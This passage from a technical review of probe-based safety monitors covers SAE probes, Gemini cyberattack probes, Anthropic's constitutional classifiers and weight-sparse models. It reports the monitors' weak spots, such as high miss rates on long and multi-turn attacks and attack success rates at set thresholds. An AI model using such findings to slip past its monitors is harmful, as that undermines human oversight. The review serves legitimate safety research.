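The study's main results compare an SAE probe with prompting, so they do not measure this advantage. The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers prompted the same language model to find personal data. It was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting other models that performed comparably. Both comparisons show the value of probes in general, since a probe on raw activations costs about the same as the SAE probe.

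DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and did better when partial matches counted. On English-only data from the training distribution, SAE probes had no advantage over probes on raw activations. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, because its business is interpretability and Rakuten was its partner.

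The choice of classifier may explain part of the advantage. Goodfire used a random forest on the latents and XGBoost on the raw activations, having found that each worked best on that type of input. Both methods are tree-based, and Grinsztajn and colleagues' rotation test showed that such methods do better when individual columns are meaningful. Goodfire suggests several other explanations, including its relatively small dictionary, which may split concepts over fewer latents.

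Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, also found that SAE probes beat raw activation probes when little compute was available at inference. They used activations from GPT-4o, and one of their datasets contained 2,610 passages that experts had labeled for content such as violence and harassment. Their SAE had about d = 512,000 latents, and selecting around k = 1,000 of them worked best. For these values, k log(d/k) is about 6,200, three times the number of training passages, so the logarithmic bound is unlikely to explain the gain. Switching between L1 and L2 penalties also made no noticeable difference.

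When more computing power is available, Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing because it needs less training data. This method adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text and trains a dense probe on the resulting activations. The question makes the language model gather the relevant information, so the probe has less to learn from labels. The method requires an extra pass through the model for each text.

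### Probes in deployed monitors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed with Gemini, but the error rates below come from prepared test sets. Of the 3,175 training prompts, only 41 were multi-turn attacks, synthetic conversations that become harmful over several messages. Cybersecurity experts selected and labeled the short attacks.

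| Classifier | Short benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 63.32% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 35.91% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.40% | 29.34% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
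| Attention probe using the highest-scoring window | 0.7% | 8.58% | 26.25% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 8.58% | 13.51% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The first two probes, trained only on short prompts, missed most attacks in long ones. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and in an average over that many tokens, a 100-token request has a weight of about 0.01%. The fourth probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, although it was also trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute.

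Taking the maximum score over tokens assumes that a few tokens determine the label, which is a bias towards sparsity over positions rather than activations. The largest noise score also tends to increase with prompt length. The largest of 1,000 independent Gaussian noise scores averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 900,000 averages about 4.8. A threshold chosen on short prompts may therefore be too low for long ones. One probe that used only the highest-scoring token for each attention head flagged 82% of the long benign prompts.

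A shortage of training examples may partly explain the high miss rates on multi-turn attacks, because Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of these attacks without any training on this task. The linear probe's results may also understate what such probes can do. On other datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median ROC-AUC of 0.81, compared with at least 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression. They attributed the gap to training settings designed for larger probes.

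Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is too high when attacks are rare and every alarm blocks a user. A two-stage system reduces this problem by sending uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

Anthropic uses a similar design. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. Averaging over all tokens again worked poorly on long inputs. Their better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

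Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then built a linear probe into a complete system. Another classifier supplied soft labels for the synthetic training conversations. Using more than about a quarter of the dataset did not improve the probe, and hard labels worked about as well as soft ones. This fits the theory of hard and soft labels if most of the conversations are clearly harmful or harmless, because hard labels then contain little sampling noise.

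The probe performed best with activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and worse with fewer layers. With this much training data, the benefit of the extra information outweighed any harm from extra irrelevant inputs. The researchers set the all-layer probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of attempts succeeded in about 7,000 conversations from earlier tests, in which people tried to obtain harmful information.

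In December 2025, Anthropic ran the complete system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first-stage probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, which cleared most of them, leaving 0.05% of all exchanges flagged. These rates don't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for an earlier version without probes.

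### Shortcuts and how to find them

The probes at Google and Anthropic use all the activations and thousands of training examples. When a sparse probe is trained on few labels, several features may fit the labels equally well, and the probe may pick a misleading one, or shortcut. If a shortcut agrees with the label on 95% of texts, it has a 36% chance of matching the labels on 20 random texts, and a 0.6% chance of matching them on 100. But if the shortcut agrees with the label on every synthetic example, no number of synthetic examples can rule it out.

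A small example shows how an L1 penalty can make this worse. Let z be +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. The true feature equals z, and during training a shortcut equals 2z. A linear probe can produce the score z with any weights that satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1,

where w₁ is the weight on the true feature and w₂ is the weight on the shortcut. The smallest sum of absolute weights is at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5, so the L1 penalty selects only the shortcut. The smallest sum of squares is at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, so with an L2 penalty the true feature still contributes a fifth of the score.

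If the shortcut is always zero in real use, the L1 probe gives every text the same score. The L2 probe still ranks positives above negatives, though its scores are a fifth as large. If the shortcut instead indicates the wrong label, both probes fail. The optimizer can also affect whether a network relies on a shortcut.

The advantage of a sparse probe is that people can inspect the features it uses. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained an L1-penalised classifier on SAE latents to identify harmful prompts about biological weapons, then examined the texts that activated the most important latents. They described this work, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), as preliminary. One latent that counted strongly as evidence of harmlessness responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts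 in three synthetic datasets, and most of the prompts that activated it were harmless.

Inspection therefore revealed a correlation in the training data that had little to do with harm. When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets and did not change on a dataset labeled "human". The drop was probably because the synthetic test data shared the correlation. A classifier trained on raw activations had learned the same shortcut, but sparse features made it easier to notice.

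The SAE classifier did better under one large shift, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. The researchers had trained this SAE on extra biology text, which improved most of its results.

Simpler classifiers are easier to inspect but may be less accurate. Bricken and colleagues could describe a small decision tree by the three latents it used, but decision trees performed worse than logistic regression. A latent's description can also be incomplete, as with the living-room latent that failed on French text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that high probe accuracy is only correlational evidence. Goodfire says the features in its SAE probe are very interpretable but has not reported results on this.

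Once inspection has identified a possible shortcut, labeling a few carefully chosen texts can test it. If labels are noise-free, one text on which the shortcut and the true feature disagree is enough to rule out the shortcut. If the two agree on 95% of texts, labeling randomly chosen texts finds a disagreement only once in 20 attempts on average, and synthetic data may contain none. Searching real texts for disagreements can therefore make much better use of a small number of labels.

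### Making the model itself sparse

SAEs are used to find separate concepts in a model that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead train weight-sparse transformers to encourage concepts to separate during training. After each AdamW update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer and fewer until they reach the target number. Each unit can then take input from only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

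Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. In one model, the circuit for this task (the parts that carry it out) has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head then copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The model could still do a task when the researchers fixed every unit outside its circuit at its average value, but removing the circuit's units severely harmed performance.

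A probe for the type of quotation mark would need only one input in this model, so the theory predicts it could learn from very few labels. But Gao and colleagues did not train probes or measure how many labels they would need.

Gao and colleagues predicted a failure from their understanding of a circuit. Their model averaged a signal from opening brackets over the whole context to track how deeply Python lists were nested. They realised that a very long list would dilute this average, much as long prompts dilute an averaged probe score. As they predicted, the model made more mistakes on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

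For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units, though less so than in ordinary models. Some units also encoded information in how strongly they were active, so knowing whether they were on or off was not enough.

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser reduces the model's ability to predict text. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both ability and interpretability. Gao and colleagues note that specifying which L of N weights are nonzero takes on the order of L log N bits, just as specifying k relevant inputs out of d takes on the order of k log d. They struggled to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and consider weight-sparse models unlikely ever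 to match the most capable models.

A possibility that requires less compute is to connect a weight-sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with small networks that translate between its activations and the dense model's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This greatly increased the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest training such sparse models on narrow but important behaviours such as deception, which would avoid having to reproduce everything a large model can do.
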